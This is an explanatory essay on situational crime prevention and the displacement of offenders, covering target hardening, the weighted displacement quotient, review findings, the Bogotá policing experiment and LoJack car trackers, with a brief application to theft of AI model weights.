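# Situational crime prevention, target hardening and the displacement of attackers

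## Situational crime prevention and the displacement objection

Situational crime prevention is the practice of changing the immediate setting to make crime harder, riskier or less rewarding. Its best-known technique is target hardening, which makes a particular target physically or technically harder to attack, for example with a lock or barrier. The standing objection to the approach is displacement, in which a crime blocked by a preventive measure is instead committed elsewhere, at another time, in another way or by another person.

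The displacement objection is that security measures may move crime rather than prevent it. For example, a household fits a good deadlock and ground-floor window locks. A burglar tries the door, cannot open it in the minute or so he is willing to spend, and walks away. The household cannot tell whether he went home, in which case the locks prevented a burglary, or broke in next door, in which case they only moved it and the street is no safer.

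National figures give some reassurance about displacement. *Domestic burglary drop and the security hypothesis* (Tseloni, Farrell and colleagues, 2017) analysed crime-survey data for England and Wales from 1992 to 2011/12 and found strong signs that the spread of household security, especially door and window locks combined with security lighting, helped to cause the fall in burglary. But locks were spreading quickly across the whole country, so the finding may not apply to a street with one locked house, where a burglar still has plenty of easier targets.

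### Twenty-five ways to change a setting

Ronald Clarke, the criminologist most closely associated with the approach, helped to develop it while heading a research unit at the Home Office, the British interior ministry. He and his colleagues asked what makes an offence easy in a particular car park or shop, whereas most criminologists asked why some people are more inclined to crime than others and looked to upbringing or personality for the answer. In *Opportunity Makes the Thief*, Felson and Clarke (1998) called opportunity a root cause of crime, because nobody can commit an offence without the physical means and the chance to do it. They also cited experiments from the 1920s in which American researchers gave schoolchildren chances to cheat on tests, lie about it and steal coins. Only a few children resisted every temptation, and most were dishonest some of the time.

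If opportunities cause crime, removing them reduces the total amount of crime, but if they only affect where and when a determined person offends, removing them moves crime to other places or times without reducing it.

The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Twenty Five Techniques of Situational Prevention* gives the fullest list of techniques, in five groups. Some techniques raise the effort of offending, as a steering-column lock does for a car thief. Others raise the risk (a burglar alarm), cut the reward (an ink tag that spoils a stolen coat), remove provocations (separate enclosures for rival football fans) or remove excuses (signs reminding shoppers that shoplifting is stealing). Target hardening is first on the list, in the effort group, which also includes access control and baggage screening. Security guards, whom many people would count as target hardening, are in the risk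 group.

Clarke's 1997 list of sixteen techniques had no provocations group. The psychologist Richard Wortley then argued that settings can create the wish to offend as well as the chance, through crowding, frustration or the example of other people. Cornish and Clarke (2003), in *Opportunities, Precipitators and Criminal Decisions*, responded by adding the group and enlarging the list to twenty-five, though they thought his point held only for particular settings, crimes and criminals. Their disagreement matters because the displacement objection has force only where the motive outlasts the blocked opportunity, and advocates of situational prevention usually take the motive for granted. A man who throws a punch because somebody jostled him in a packed bar had no plan to fight that he would take to another bar if the landlord made more space.

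### The offender's reckoning

The approach rests on three theories: the rational choice perspective, routine activity, and crime pattern theory, which deals with where offenders come across their targets. Derek Cornish and Clarke, who developed the rational choice perspective, assume that offenders roughly weigh effort, risk and reward. According to Felson and Clarke, offenders consider a few costs and benefits at a time, seldom have good information, and pay more attention to the chance of being stopped on the spot than to eventual punishment. Their choices also depend on the purpose of the crime. A joyrider wants a car with good acceleration, a thief who sells parts may prefer an older model, and someone who only wants to get home takes whichever car is easiest to steal.

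A blocked offender will therefore switch to something else only when the alternative is worth the trouble. Cornish and Clarke (1987), in *Understanding crime displacement*, called each kind of crime's mix of opportunities, costs and benefits its "choice-structuring properties". One crime can mostly replace another only if their mixes are similar. Motorcycle theft in Germany fits this well. In 1980 the authorities introduced on-the-spot fines for riding without a helmet, which made a thief who had not brought one conspicuous. Felson and Clarke report that motorcycle thefts nationally fell from 153,153 in 1980 to 54,208 in 1986, while car thefts rose by only about 6,000 and bicycle thefts ended lower than they began. Clarke and Weisburd, in *Diffusion of Crime Control Benefits*, suggest that few thieves switched because neither a car nor a bicycle provides the thrill of a motorcycle. Cars may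 also be harder to steal, and bicycles do not take the thief as far.

In 1979 Lawrence Cohen and Marcus Felson set out routine activity theory, which holds that a predatory crime happens when a likely offender meets a suitable target and no capable guardian is there. The guardian is rarely a police officer, and the mere presence of a neighbour or doorman can be enough. Because all three conditions have to coincide, crime can rise without any increase in the number of criminals. Felson and Clarke use this to explain the growth of burglary in the United States and western Europe in the 1960s and 1970s, when more women took full-time jobs, leaving more homes empty during the day, and household goods became lighter. They report that the best predictor of the annual burglary rate was the weight of the smallest television set on sale that year.

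Clarke and Weisburd conclude from this theory that if suitable targets become fewer and guardians more numerous, crime should fall with no threat of displacement. That seems right when many targets change at once, but one new deadlock hardly alters the number of suitable targets on a street. The rational choice account is more useful in that case. It implies that the risk of displacement depends on how similar the neighbouring houses are to the one with the lock, and they are usually very similar.

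### The hydraulic view and the replies to it

At the other extreme is what criminologists call the hydraulic view. It holds that offenders' dispositions fix the amount of crime, so if a lock or a guard stops crime in one place, the same amount comes out in another, like water under pressure. Felson and Clarke sum up this assumption as "bad will out" and describe several versions of it. In some, the urge to offend builds up until the person has to release it. In others, the drive is too strong for any barrier, or professional criminals and drug addicts need a certain income from crime to maintain their way of life.

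Few people seem to defend the hydraulic view in this pure form. Barnes pointed out in 1995 that nearly all statements of it came from supporters of situational prevention who were trying to refute it. It is better to treat it as the limiting case, in which every blocked crime reappears, than as a rival school.

The shortest reply comes from Nick Tilley, a British criminologist who co-wrote the burglary paper with Tseloni and colleagues. He asks whether crime would go up if everyone removed all existing security. Hardly anyone would say no. If so, existing security must be preventing some crime, and adding more should prevent more. This argument shows that the total amount of crime isn't fixed, but it doesn't show how much of the crime blocked by one extra lock moves next door. That share could still be large.

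Suicide is a harder test than most crimes, because few acts seem to come from a deeper motive. In 1958 domestic gas, which then contained a lot of carbon monoxide, accounted for 2,637 of the 5,298 suicides in England and Wales. Suppliers changed to less poisonous gas in the 1960s and then to natural gas, which has no carbon monoxide. By 1975 gas accounted for 23 suicides, and the total had fallen to 3,693. Felson and Clarke argue that people did not switch wholesale because the other methods were more painful, more frightening or harder to arrange. The figures are strong evidence against the assumption that a fixed number of such acts will occur whatever the opportunities. They are weaker evidence about burglary, because the house next door is a far closer substitute for a locked house than any other method was for gas.

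Trevor Bennett and Richard Wright interviewed 128 people in prison for residential burglary about what they did when something stopped them from finishing a job. According to Hesseling's *Displacement*, a 1994 review for the Dutch Ministry of Justice, nearly half said this had never happened to them. Of the rest, 43 per cent said they committed the burglary elsewhere, 41 per cent said they gave up, either for the time being or for good, and 16 per cent said it depended. Writers sometimes quote the 43 per cent as a share of all the burglars, but it is a share of only those who had been stopped, and represents about thirty people.

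That is still a lot of displacement, and a similar Dutch study found more, with 72 per cent of the burglars who had failed to get into a house saying they chose another target. Both groups consisted of practised burglars, and Hesseling doubts that the proportions apply to offenders in general. Even heavily committed offenders are somewhat flexible, however. Paul Cromwell and colleagues studied thirty active burglars with drug addictions, who according to the hydraulic view should have no choice but to offend. When a neighbour or a dog put one of them off, he borrowed money, shoplifted or sold something he owned as often as he found another house.

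### Six kinds of displacement

The burglar who goes next door is the most familiar example of displacement. Thomas Reppetto distinguished five kinds in 1976, and Robert Barr and Ken Pease later added a sixth. Most of the examples below come from the studies that Hesseling collected.

- Place: on a Dutch housing estate, reported thefts from cars fell from 41 to 5 after a prevention project, while thefts at another location rose from 47 to 105. The rise is bigger than the fall, so something besides displacement was probably going on.
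- Time: Detroit imposed a night curfew on juveniles, and the afternoon's share of reported crime went from 13 to 22 per cent.
- Target: after New York buses moved to exact fares in 1969, the monthly rate of bus robberies dropped by 98 per cent. Robberies on the subway, which had been growing by 46 per cent a year, began to grow by 92 per cent.
- Tactic: Amsterdam drug dealers under police pressure took to radios, disguises and foreign languages so that officers would not recognise them.
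- Crime type: among imprisoned armed robbers in a study by Thomas Gabor and colleagues, occasional robbers moved towards fraud and habitual ones towards drug dealing.
- Perpetrator: police arrest a drug dealer, the customers are still there, and somebody else takes over the trade.

Some criminologists don't count perpetrator displacement as displacement. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Defining Displacement* treats it as offender replacement, and uses "displacement" only for changes that the same offenders make so that they can carry on. That is fair as a point about motives, since the new offender was never blocked from anything, but anyone who guards a target has to worry about new offenders just as much. *e-Crime Solutions and Crime Displacement* (Smith, Wolanin and Worthington, 2003) keeps all six kinds of displacement and applies them to computer crime. As a case of perpetrator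 displacement, it suggests that controls which stop a company's employees from defrauding it may leave an opening for the contractor who installed the controls.

In practice the kinds of displacement overlap. A burglar may change neighbourhood, method and time of day at once, and Hesseling notes that this makes it very hard to measure displacement in all its forms.

Displaced crime can also be less harmful than the crime it replaces. Barr and Pease called displacement benign when the new pattern does less harm and malign when it does more. It is benign when a robber turns to petty theft, when burglaries that mostly fell on one family are spread over many households, or when a project prevents a hundred offences and fifty appear elsewhere. Smith and colleagues describe a malign case, in which better authentication keeps thieves out of bank accounts and some of them may threaten the account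 holder instead, as robbers at cash machines had already begun to do. Whether moving a burglary next door is benign or malign depends on who lives there, and it does more harm if the neighbour is a frail pensioner.

### Diffusion of benefits

Instead of displacing crime, a preventive measure can also reduce it against targets, places or times that the measure does not cover. Clarke and Weisburd coined the term "diffusion of benefits" for this effect, which earlier researchers had repeatedly found and called a halo effect, a free rider effect or a bonus. They distinguish two ways it happens.

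Offenders are deterred when they overestimate their chance of getting caught. A bus company in the north of England put working cameras on two of its 80 double-deckers and dummy cameras on three more, and vandalism and graffiti dropped sharply across the whole fleet. Publicity about several arrests helped, as did taking one of the camera buses to local schools. Children knew that cameras could identify them, but not which buses had one. University car parks in Surrey saw a similar effect. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing reports that theft and vandalism there fell from 138 incidents to 65 in the year after a camera was installed, and that the one car park outside its view improved as much as the others.

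Discouragement occurs when offenders conclude that the reward of a crime no longer justifies the effort, even if they know the risk of arrest has not changed. On a British housing estate that Pease studied, burglars often broke in to empty coin-fed gas and electricity meters. A prevention project there removed meters only from homes that had already been burgled, yet the risk of burglary fell across the estate, apparently because burglars could no longer count on finding a full meter in any given home. The project also included better locks and a neighbourhood watch, so the drop cannot be credited to the meter removal alone.

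Deterrence of this sort depends on a mistake that offenders can discover. In April 1965 New York enlarged its subway police from 1,219 officers to more than 3,100 to patrol between eight in the evening and four in the morning. Robberies fell immediately, both day and night. The effect wore off after about eight months, and robberies grew much faster during the day, when there were no extra patrols, than at night.

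### Where a blocked offender looks next

According to crime pattern theory, offenders look for targets in the places they know well, which are the streets around home and work and the routes between them. John Eck proposed in 1993 that offenders are less likely to take up an opportunity the farther it is from these places, an idea known as familiarity decay. Unfamiliar places take effort to explore, and their risks and rewards are harder to judge. Displaced crime should therefore tend to stay nearby, and where there are no suitable targets nearby, displacement may not occur. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Don't be discouraged by the displacement doomsters* applies the same idea in its advice that police can predict displacement by working out which changes would be easiest for the offender.

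A burglar deterred by a new deadlock is unlikely to cross the city for another house, because he knows his own area better, but he quite likely knows the house next door too. Felson and Clarke's account of drug markets suggests how a place can still lack substitutes. Dealers may have picked a corner because it is easy to reach by car, close to a bus stop, near their own homes and beside a pub and a public telephone. Few other corners offer all of that, and rival dealers may already hold the ones that do.

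The same question now arises for AI companies, because anyone who copies a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, can run it without the company's permission. A state attacker (a hacking or espionage group working for a government) that cannot steal one company's weights may give up or turn to a less secure company with a similar model.

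## How displacement is measured and what the reviews found

Criminologists can rarely follow a blocked offender to see what he does next, just as outsiders can seldom see a state attacker turn from one company to another, so most studies infer displacement from crime counts. If burglary falls on an estate where the council has fitted better locks and rises in the streets around it, some of the burglars have probably moved. But the rise may also be chance or part of an increase across the whole town, and burglars who went farther away would not appear in the counts.

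### Protected, catchment and control areas

To allow for general trends, the standard design compares crime in three areas before and after a measure begins. The protected area is where the measure operates, and the catchment area, also called a buffer zone, is the surrounding area where displaced crime would most likely appear. The control area is a similar place that the measure should not affect, so its crime counts indicate what would probably have happened in the other two areas without the measure.

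Bowers and Johnson (2003), in *Measuring the Geographical Displacement and Diffusion of Benefit Effects*, combined these counts into a single figure, the weighted displacement quotient (WDQ). It is the change in the catchment area divided by the change in the protected area, each taken relative to the control area. If P, D and C are the crime counts in the protected, catchment and control areas, and 0 and 1 mean before and after, the formula is:

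WDQ = (D₁/C₁ − D₀/C₀) ÷ (P₁/C₁ − P₀/C₀)

The quotient is a proportion, so it does not give the number of crimes that a scheme prevented. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Formulas for the WDQ and TNE to Measure Displacement and Diffusion* has a second formula for that, the total net effect (TNE):

TNE = [P₀ × (C₁/C₀) − P₁] + [D₀ × (C₁/C₀) − D₁]

The first bracket is the earlier count in the protected area, adjusted for the trend in the control area, minus the later count. The second bracket is the same calculation for the catchment area, and is negative if crime there rose by more than the trend.

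Suppose a council fits better locks to every house on an estate, and burglaries there fall from 100 in the year before to 60 in the year after. Burglaries in the surrounding streets rise from 100 to 110, while those in a control area elsewhere in the town stay at 1,000. As a proportion of the control area's total, burglaries in the surrounding streets rise from 0.10 to 0.11, a change of 0.01, and those on the estate fall from 0.10 to 0.06, a change of −0.04. The quotient is 0.01 divided by −0.04, or −0.25. The total net effect is the 40 burglaries prevented on the estate minus the 10 extra ones around it, or 30.

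The net effect equals the number of crimes prevented in the protected area multiplied by one plus the quotient, here 40 × 0.75. A quotient of −0.25 means that extra burglaries nearby offset a quarter of those prevented. The table changes only the example's later count for the surrounding streets. Its last column follows the scale that Bowers and Johnson published and that Ratcliffe and Breen reproduce in *Crime Diffusion and Displacement*.

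| Burglaries in the surrounding streets afterwards | Quotient | Net burglaries prevented | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 1.25 | 90 | Diffusion of benefits larger than the direct effect |
| 60 | 1 | 80 | Diffusion equal to the direct effect |
| 80 | 0.5 | 60 | Diffusion smaller than the direct effect |
| 100 | 0 | 40 | Neither diffusion nor displacement |
| 110 | −0.25 | 30 | Displacement smaller than the direct effect |
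| 140 | −1 | 0 | Displacement cancels the direct effect |
| 150 | −1.25 | −10 | Worse than doing nothing |

The hydraulic view predicts a quotient of −1 every time, provided that the catchment area is large enough to catch everything that moves.

The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Illustration of the Use of the GE, NE, WDQ, and TNE* uses a real project in a deprived neighbourhood of mostly rented homes in Lancashire, in north-west England, where police combined enforcement with youth work and better lighting and fencing. Crime fell from 207 to 110 in the neighbourhood and from 178 to 157 in the catchment area, while it rose from 308 to 318 in the control area. By the second formula, the project prevented about 131 crimes, 104 in the neighbourhood and 27 around it. The Center prints the quotient as 0.411, but its own counts give 0.26, and only 0.26 agrees with the net effect (104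 × 1.26 is 131). Both values indicate some diffusion of benefits, but the printed one overstates it by more than half.

### How the quotient can mislead

The result depends heavily on the control area. In the invented example, if burglary in the control area had gone up to 1,100, the surrounding streets would have followed the general trend exactly, the quotient would be zero, and the locks would have prevented 50 burglaries. If the control area had dropped to 900 instead, with the same figures for the estate and the surrounding streets, the quotient would be −0.67 and the net gain only 10. Bowers and Johnson list this dependence among the difficulties of their method. They also ask how far anyone can credit a change in the surrounding streets to the scheme, and how long any displacement lasts.

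The quotient also makes sense only if crime fell in the protected area. Suppose burglaries rose from 100 to 120 on the estate and from 100 to 110 around it. The quotient would be +0.5, which looks like diffusion of benefits, although the locks had apparently produced no benefit to spread. Bowers and Johnson therefore attribute displacement to a scheme only where crime in the protected area fell. Ratcliffe and Breen also report the numerator and denominator separately, so that readers can spot a failed scheme.

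Drawing the catchment area takes local knowledge. The easiest method is to draw a ring of fixed width around the protected area, but the ring may include land across a river or a busy road that offenders seldom cross, or streets that belong to another gang. Ratcliffe and Breen warn that crimes in such places are unrelated to displacement and inflate the count. They developed this advice using a 2005 police operation in Camden, New Jersey, that put extra patrols in the places with the most crime. Crime fell markedly in those places, and some of the benefit spread to the surrounding zone.

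In *Using the Weighted Displacement Quotient To Explore Crime Displacement*, Cahill (2011) studied public housing sites that the authorities were rebuilding in Milwaukee and Washington. She drew two rings around each site, one reaching 1,000 feet and the other covering the next 1,000 feet, to see how far any effect extended. The Washington results showed a diffusion of benefits and were much the same across rings and periods. The Milwaukee results were mixed, and some quotients pointed to displacement.

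Cahill calls the quotient descriptive, and it includes no test of whether chance could have produced the result. If burglaries happen independently of one another, a yearly count that averages 100 will usually fall between 80 and 120, so a rise from 100 to 110 around the estate could easily be chance. Applying the same reasoning to all six counts in the example gives a plausible range for the net effect, from 12 extra burglaries to 72 prevented. The drop on the estate is too big to be chance, but a council with these figures could not rule out that all 40 burglaries had moved nearby. Real crime counts also tend to vary more than this calculation assumes.

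### What the reviews found

Pooling results from many schemes reduces the influence of chance. The earliest reviews simply counted how many studies found displacement. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *The Evidence on Displacement*, John Eck found little or no displacement in 30 of the 33 studies he reviewed in 1993, and a substantial amount in the other three. Of the 55 studies in Hesseling's review a year later, 22 reported no displacement, and six of those 22 reported a diffusion of benefits.

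Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, gathered 102 evaluations of situational crime prevention. They concluded that displacement was the exception, and that where it did occur it was usually smaller than the gain. Many evaluations looked for several kinds of displacement, or looked in several places, so the 102 evaluations contained 572 separate tests. Displacement appeared in 26 per cent of the tests and diffusion of benefits in 27 per cent. The Center gives the breakdown by kind:

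| Kind | Tests | Displacement found | Diffusion found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Place | 272 | 62 | 100 |
| Crime type | 140 | 36 | 22 |
| Target | 80 | 26 | 19 |
| Tactic | 49 | 11 | 6 |
| Time | 31 | 11 | 5 |
| All | 572 | 146 | 152 |

The totals in the bottom row are nearly tied only because of the tests of place, where there were 100 cases of diffusion and 62 of displacement. Displacement is ahead in each of the other four rows, which together have 84 cases of displacement and 52 of diffusion. The usual summary, that a benefit is at least as likely to spread as a crime is to move, therefore holds for neighbouring streets but not for the other kinds of displacement. This makes it hard to apply the summary to hackers, who do not choose their victims by street.

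The rates in the other rows may be higher than a random sample of schemes would show, because researchers choose what to test for and may look for a change of target or time mainly where they already suspect one. This could also explain why tests for a change of time, which were the rarest, showed displacement most often.

The table also records only whether the original researchers saw any displacement, so two displaced burglaries count the same as two hundred. Guerette and Bowers could estimate how much displacement occurred in 13 of the studies. According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, the gain in the protected areas was on average larger than any displacement to nearby areas. This finding is more useful to a council deciding whether to fit locks, though it comes from about an eighth of the evaluations.

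Two later reviews pooled the size of the effects. Bowers, Johnson and colleagues (2011), in *Spatial Displacement And Diffusion Of Benefits Among Geographically Focused Policing Initiatives*, found 44 studies of police work concentrated on particular places. Only 16 had before-and-after counts for the protected, catchment and control areas. Across these 16, crime fell significantly in the protected areas. The average change in the catchment areas leaned towards diffusion, but it was small enough to be due to chance. With another 20 studies included that lacked usable control data, crime still fell in most of the protected areas and most of the catchment areas. Without control areas, some of that fall could be part of a general decline in crime.

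Most displacement research covers only a few streets, and displacement from a whole district could differ. *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits* (2014), by Cody Telep and colleagues, collected 43 studies of medium-sized and large areas and combined the effects from 20 of them. Crime fell significantly in the protected areas, with no significant displacement or diffusion overall. The reviews share authors and some studies, so their agreement is somewhat weaker evidence than it appears.

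The New Deal for Communities, a British programme for deprived neighbourhoods, gave a similar result on a larger scale. The Center reports that evaluators found displacement in 2 per cent of the 383 zones around the neighbourhoods and a spread of benefits in 23 per cent. They found no sign of either in the remaining 75 per cent, so most schemes seem to have little effect on crime nearby.

### Why 26 per cent and 55 per cent can both be right

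A more recent review by CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, appears to find far more displacement. It covered studies published up to March 2021 on measures meant to deter crime. Of the 69 that tried to measure displacement, 38 (55 per cent) found signs of it.

The reviews differ mainly in what the reviewers counted. Suppose an evaluation of new street lights checks whether robbery moved to the next street, the street after that, daylight hours, shops or car theft, and finds a change only in daylight hours. Guerette and Bowers would record five tests and one case of displacement, which is 20 per cent. CREST would record one study with displacement, which is 100 per cent. The 102 evaluations in the 2009 review contained between five and six tests on average. If every test had an independent 26 per cent chance of finding displacement, about four in five evaluations would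 find it at least once. Tests within one evaluation tend to give similar results, so the true share should be lower, which is consistent with the 55 per cent figure. Hesseling also counted studies and got a similar result, with 60 per cent reporting at least some displacement.

So we should expect some form of displacement about half the time (55 per cent), and any one particular kind in about a quarter of cases (26 per cent). These percentages describe how often displacement occurs, not how much crime moves. The 26 per cent figure, for example, does not mean that a quarter of blocked burglaries happen elsewhere.

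CREST also concluded that diffusion is more likely than displacement, because 30 of the 33 studies that measured diffusion found it. This conclusion seems too strong. Fewer than half as many studies measured diffusion as displacement, and researchers who see crime fall nearby have a good reason to measure and report it, while those who see no change may not mention diffusion. Ratcliffe and Breen complain that few researchers set out to look for it. CREST also warns that many of the studies are designed in ways that make it hard to tell whether the prevention measure caused the change nearby. The 2009 review's figure of 27 per cent is probably a better guide, at least to how often tests find diffusion.

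CREST's breakdown by type of measure shows mixed results for target hardening. Some schemes with gates and locks displaced crime to nearby places, while others reduced crime there too. In two studies of burglary prevention, including stronger doors, the burglars changed their methods. Half of the 28 studies that found crime moving to other places concerned surveillance, mainly police patrols. Offenders tended to shift their crimes to different times when they thought the extra patrols were temporary.

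### Jersey City and Bogotá

Most of the evaluations in these reviews tested whether a scheme worked and looked at displacement only as a side issue. David Weisburd, Clarke's co-author on diffusion of benefits, led a study in Jersey City, New Jersey, that focused on displacement. The police cracked down on street markets for drugs and prostitution. Weisburd and colleagues sent observers to the targeted sites and to two catchment areas, and talked to people who worked in the markets.

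According to Ratcliffe and Breen's summary of the results, published in 2006, disorder fell significantly in both the targeted sites and the catchment areas. Prostitution and drug activity also fell in both, though the drop in drug activity could have been due to chance. Many interviewees were reluctant to set up somewhere new. The Center similarly reports little evidence that women moved to other areas after a crackdown on street prostitution in London. Many gave up the trade, which they had taken up as an easy way to earn money.

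These studies are unusually detailed, but they concern businesses tied to a place, like the drug corners that Felson and Clarke described. A burglar who moves to the next street loses no customers and seldom has to fight a rival for it, so moving should be easier for him than it was for the sellers in Jersey City.

The biggest test so far was in Bogotá, Colombia, where a new city government agreed in 2016 to try out extra policing and street maintenance. Blattman, Green and colleagues (2017), in *Place-Based Interventions at Scale*, took 1,919 street segments with moderate to high crime, each the stretch between two junctions, and randomly assigned them to get more police, more city services, both, or neither. For eight months, patrols added 77 minutes a day to their usual 92 on 756 segments. The city also sent contractors to mend lights and clear rubbish on 201 segments.

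A typical earlier study of this kind of policing compared fewer than 30 hot spots with a similar number of others, too few to detect even quite large effects on the streets around them. Bogotá had crime figures for all of its 136,984 street segments, and 77,848 of them lay within 250 metres of a street in the experiment, so the researchers could detect much smaller effects. In larger trials, where hundreds of streets get extra police, more of the comparison streets are just around the corner from one of them. Any crime that moves there raises the comparison figure and makes the patrols look more effective than they were. Bogotá had enough streets for the researchers to sort the comparison streets by distance from the nearest street with extra police, and use as controls those too far away for displacement to affect.

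Each measure alone reduced crime only slightly, by an amount that could be due to chance. In the paper's 2018 revision, reported crime dropped by 57 per cent on the streets that got both. But few streets got both, and crime seemed to rise in nearby streets. Blattman and colleagues estimated that, overall, the experiment had increased reported crime in the city by about 1,000 offences, or 2.6 per cent, though the uncertainty range includes zero.

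The total combines an estimated rise of 1,384 property crimes, which in this study include robbery with violence, and an estimated fall of 369 violent crimes. The rise in property crime was statistically significant only by a lenient standard, and the fall in violent crime could easily be chance. The abstract of the published paper, Blattman, Green and colleagues (2021), emphasises that the data rule out a total reduction in crime of more than about 2 per cent, and does not claim that crime rose overall.

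Their explanation is that crimes with a sustained motive move more easily than crimes of passion. A man who goes out to steal a phone still wants one when he sees a patrol, so he walks on to a quieter street. If a patrol keeps a drunk from fighting, he has usually calmed down by the next morning. Bogotá's murders were mostly crimes of passion, since the mayor's office estimated that 81 per cent of those in 2015 resulted from fights. The researchers also cite drug trafficking in Mexico, where a crackdown in one municipality sent the trade into neighbouring ones, and drunk drivers in India, who took other roads to avoid police checkpoints.

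The Bogotá statistics alone are too weak to establish this, but it fits Cornish and Clarke's account of when offenders switch. The Center also expects offenders who want money, especially career criminals, to look for a replacement more often than casual offenders do.

One possible reason Bogotá's results differed so much from the reviews' is that doubling ordinary patrols is a mild measure, which may have moved thieves around the corner without making them give up. Many of the American schemes raided drug houses or worked with residents on particular problems. The Bogotá researchers also looked for displaced crime in a wider zone, at 250 metres and more, whereas earlier studies had mostly looked one or two blocks away. Small studies can also miss a modest amount of displacement spread over many streets. Blattman and colleagues accept that the earlier evidence favours diffusion on balance,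 but think the reviews understate how uncertain it is, which seems right, particularly for property crime.

### What the counts miss

The Bogotá figures also illustrate why distant displacement is hard to detect. An extra 1,000 offences across 77,848 street segments is about one more offence for every 78 segments in eight months, too few for residents to notice or for an ordinary evaluation to detect. Widening the catchment area does not help much, because the random variation grows with it. Ten displaced burglaries are hard enough to detect in streets that usually have 100 a year. In a district that has 10,000, the yearly count can easily vary by 200 in either direction by chance.

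Displacement over a longer distance can even make a scheme look better. Suppose that ten of the burglaries prevented on the invented estate moved to the surrounding streets and another ten to the control area, which goes from 1,000 to 1,010. The true net gain is now 20 burglaries prevented, but the formula gives 32 because it treats the rise in the control area as a general trend that the locks held back on the estate. Researchers can reduce this risk by choosing a distant control area, but it is then less likely to resemble the protected one. Even the Bogotá trial could not resolve this problem, because Blattman and colleagues ignored any crime that moved more than 500 metres. They acknowledge that some thieves must have gone to distant streets with good targets.

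Another weakness is the reliance on police records. A survey of residents in Bogotá suggested that police records there captured only about a fifth of crimes. The Center warns that displaced offenders may leave the area for which researchers have data, or switch to offences that victims rarely report, such as shoplifting, or that are hard to detect, such as internet fraud. It therefore accepts that the reviews may undercount displacement, but still considers displacement a much smaller problem than people used to believe.

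Short studies may also miss displacement. According to the Center, even highly motivated offenders need time to scout new places or learn new methods, so crime falls for a while after a measure blocks their usual places or methods. An evaluation that stops after a few months could record that lull as a success.

Few studies have tested for target displacement, in which the attacker picks a different victim. Only 80 of the 572 tests in the 2009 review (14 per cent) looked for it, and about a third of those found it. CREST found signs of it in just one study, in which burglaries of homes fell and burglaries of businesses rose after a scheme in which residents marked their property. But CREST does not report how many of its 69 studies looked for target displacement, so the lack of findings may be because few of them did.

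In principle, the same formulas work for targets as well as places. The Center for Problem-Oriented Policing says they can be used for any kind of displacement if the groups compared are logically related, roughly proportionate in size, and free of contamination, meaning that the prevention measure does not affect the control group. If half the jewellers in a town fitted security shutters, the other half could serve as the catchment area and the jewellers of a distant town as the control.

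This method works poorly when there are only a few valuable targets. Suppose that one frontier developer, a company that trains AI models at or near the most capable level, starts protecting its model weights much better. Every other frontier developer is then a possible substitute target and belongs in the catchment area, which leaves none to serve as a control. The counts would also be so small that a fall from one theft to none could be luck, and a company may not know that somebody has copied its weights. The people most likely to move to another target, such as spies with a lasting interest in one technology, are therefore the hardest to study by counting crimes. Evidence about them has to come from individual cases and from other offenders who faced a similar choice.

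## When hardening moves crime to other targets: cars and banks

Car thieves and bank robbers often choose between a protected target and a similar unprotected one, and their crimes are better recorded than those of spies. Insurers record stolen cars by model, age and place, and Italian banks report robberies by branch. In several countries, a new protection reached some cars and not others for reasons that had little to do with where theft was rising. Economists call this a natural experiment because they can compare protected and unprotected targets much as they would in a trial. The results vary a great deal, even for the same device. A tracker that reduced theft for all cars in American cities led thieves in Mexico to steal more cars that did not have it.

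### A hidden tracker and an advertised one

LoJack is a radio transmitter about the size of a pack of cards that installers hide inside a car. When the owner reports a theft, the company switches it on remotely, and receivers on the ground or in aircraft guide the police to the car, even if it is in a warehouse or a shipping container. The company says that police recover 90 per cent of LoJack-equipped stolen cars within 24 hours.

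LoJack, a device that leads police to a stolen car, began operating in Massachusetts in 1986. In the United States, nothing on the outside of a car shows that it has one. Ayres and Levitt (1998), in *Measuring Positive Externalities from Unobservable Victim Precaution*, found that after LoJack arrived, car theft fell sharply in central cities and more modestly in the rest of the state, while other crimes hardly changed. Any car a thief took might lead the police to him, so owners without LoJack benefited as much as those with it, a clear case of diffusion of benefits. Buyers therefore received less than a tenth of the total benefit, and Ayres and Levitt argue that too few people bought the device as a result.

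The size of the effect is less certain than its direction. According to the National Bureau of Economic Research summary *Lojack Benefits All Car Owners in its Area*, car theft fell by 50 per cent in Boston, 35 per cent in Newark and almost 20 per cent in Los Angeles after LoJack arrived. But car theft began to fall nationwide after 1991, so some of these falls would probably have happened anyway. Ayres and Levitt estimate that theft drops by 60 per cent when only 2 per cent of cars have the device, which is a large effect to attribute to so few cars.

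In Mexico, Ford secured exclusive use of LoJack for a time and installed it free in certain new models, starting with the Windstar minivan in 2001. By 2003 nine models had it, but only in four states, including Mexico City and Guadalajara. Ford's dealers ran a long publicity campaign about which models were protected. The transmitter was still hidden, but a thief only had to recognise the model to know that a car was protected.

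In *Deterrence and Geographical Externalities in Auto Theft*, Gonzalez-Navarro (2013) used insurers' records of stolen cars from 1999 to 2004. Displaced thefts would have distorted any comparison with unprotected states, so he compared each group of cars with its own past and allowed for the trend in each state. Thefts of protected cars fell by 48 per cent, from 247 a year to 128. Thefts of the same models in states without the programme rose by 52 per cent, or about 22 a year. So about 18 per cent of the 119 thefts of protected cars prevented each year moved to other states.

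Most of the displaced thefts seem to have happened fairly close by. In states up to 320 kilometres from a protected one, the risk of theft for these models rose by 156 per cent. In states farther away, the increase was small enough to be due to chance. Over half of vehicle thefts in Mexico happen at gunpoint, so even a small number of displaced thefts could do serious harm.

Thieves' uncertainty also protected some owners in Mexico. The recovery service was free for a year and then cost about $100 a year. Only 60 per cent of owners renewed it, but thieves could not tell which ones. The risk of theft was 51 per cent lower in a car's first year on the road and 44 per cent lower in its second, so the owners who stopped paying kept most of the protection.

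### Why thieves wanted the same model

Gonzalez-Navarro found no clear increase in thefts of other makes under Ford's programme in Mexico, either in the protected states or elsewhere. He concludes that much of the theft served the market in stolen parts. A thief who sells Windstar parts needs a Windstar, so an unprotected one in the next state is more useful to him than a different minivan nearby. If most thieves had only wanted getaway cars, for which almost any car will do, the programme would have pushed them to other makes on the same streets.

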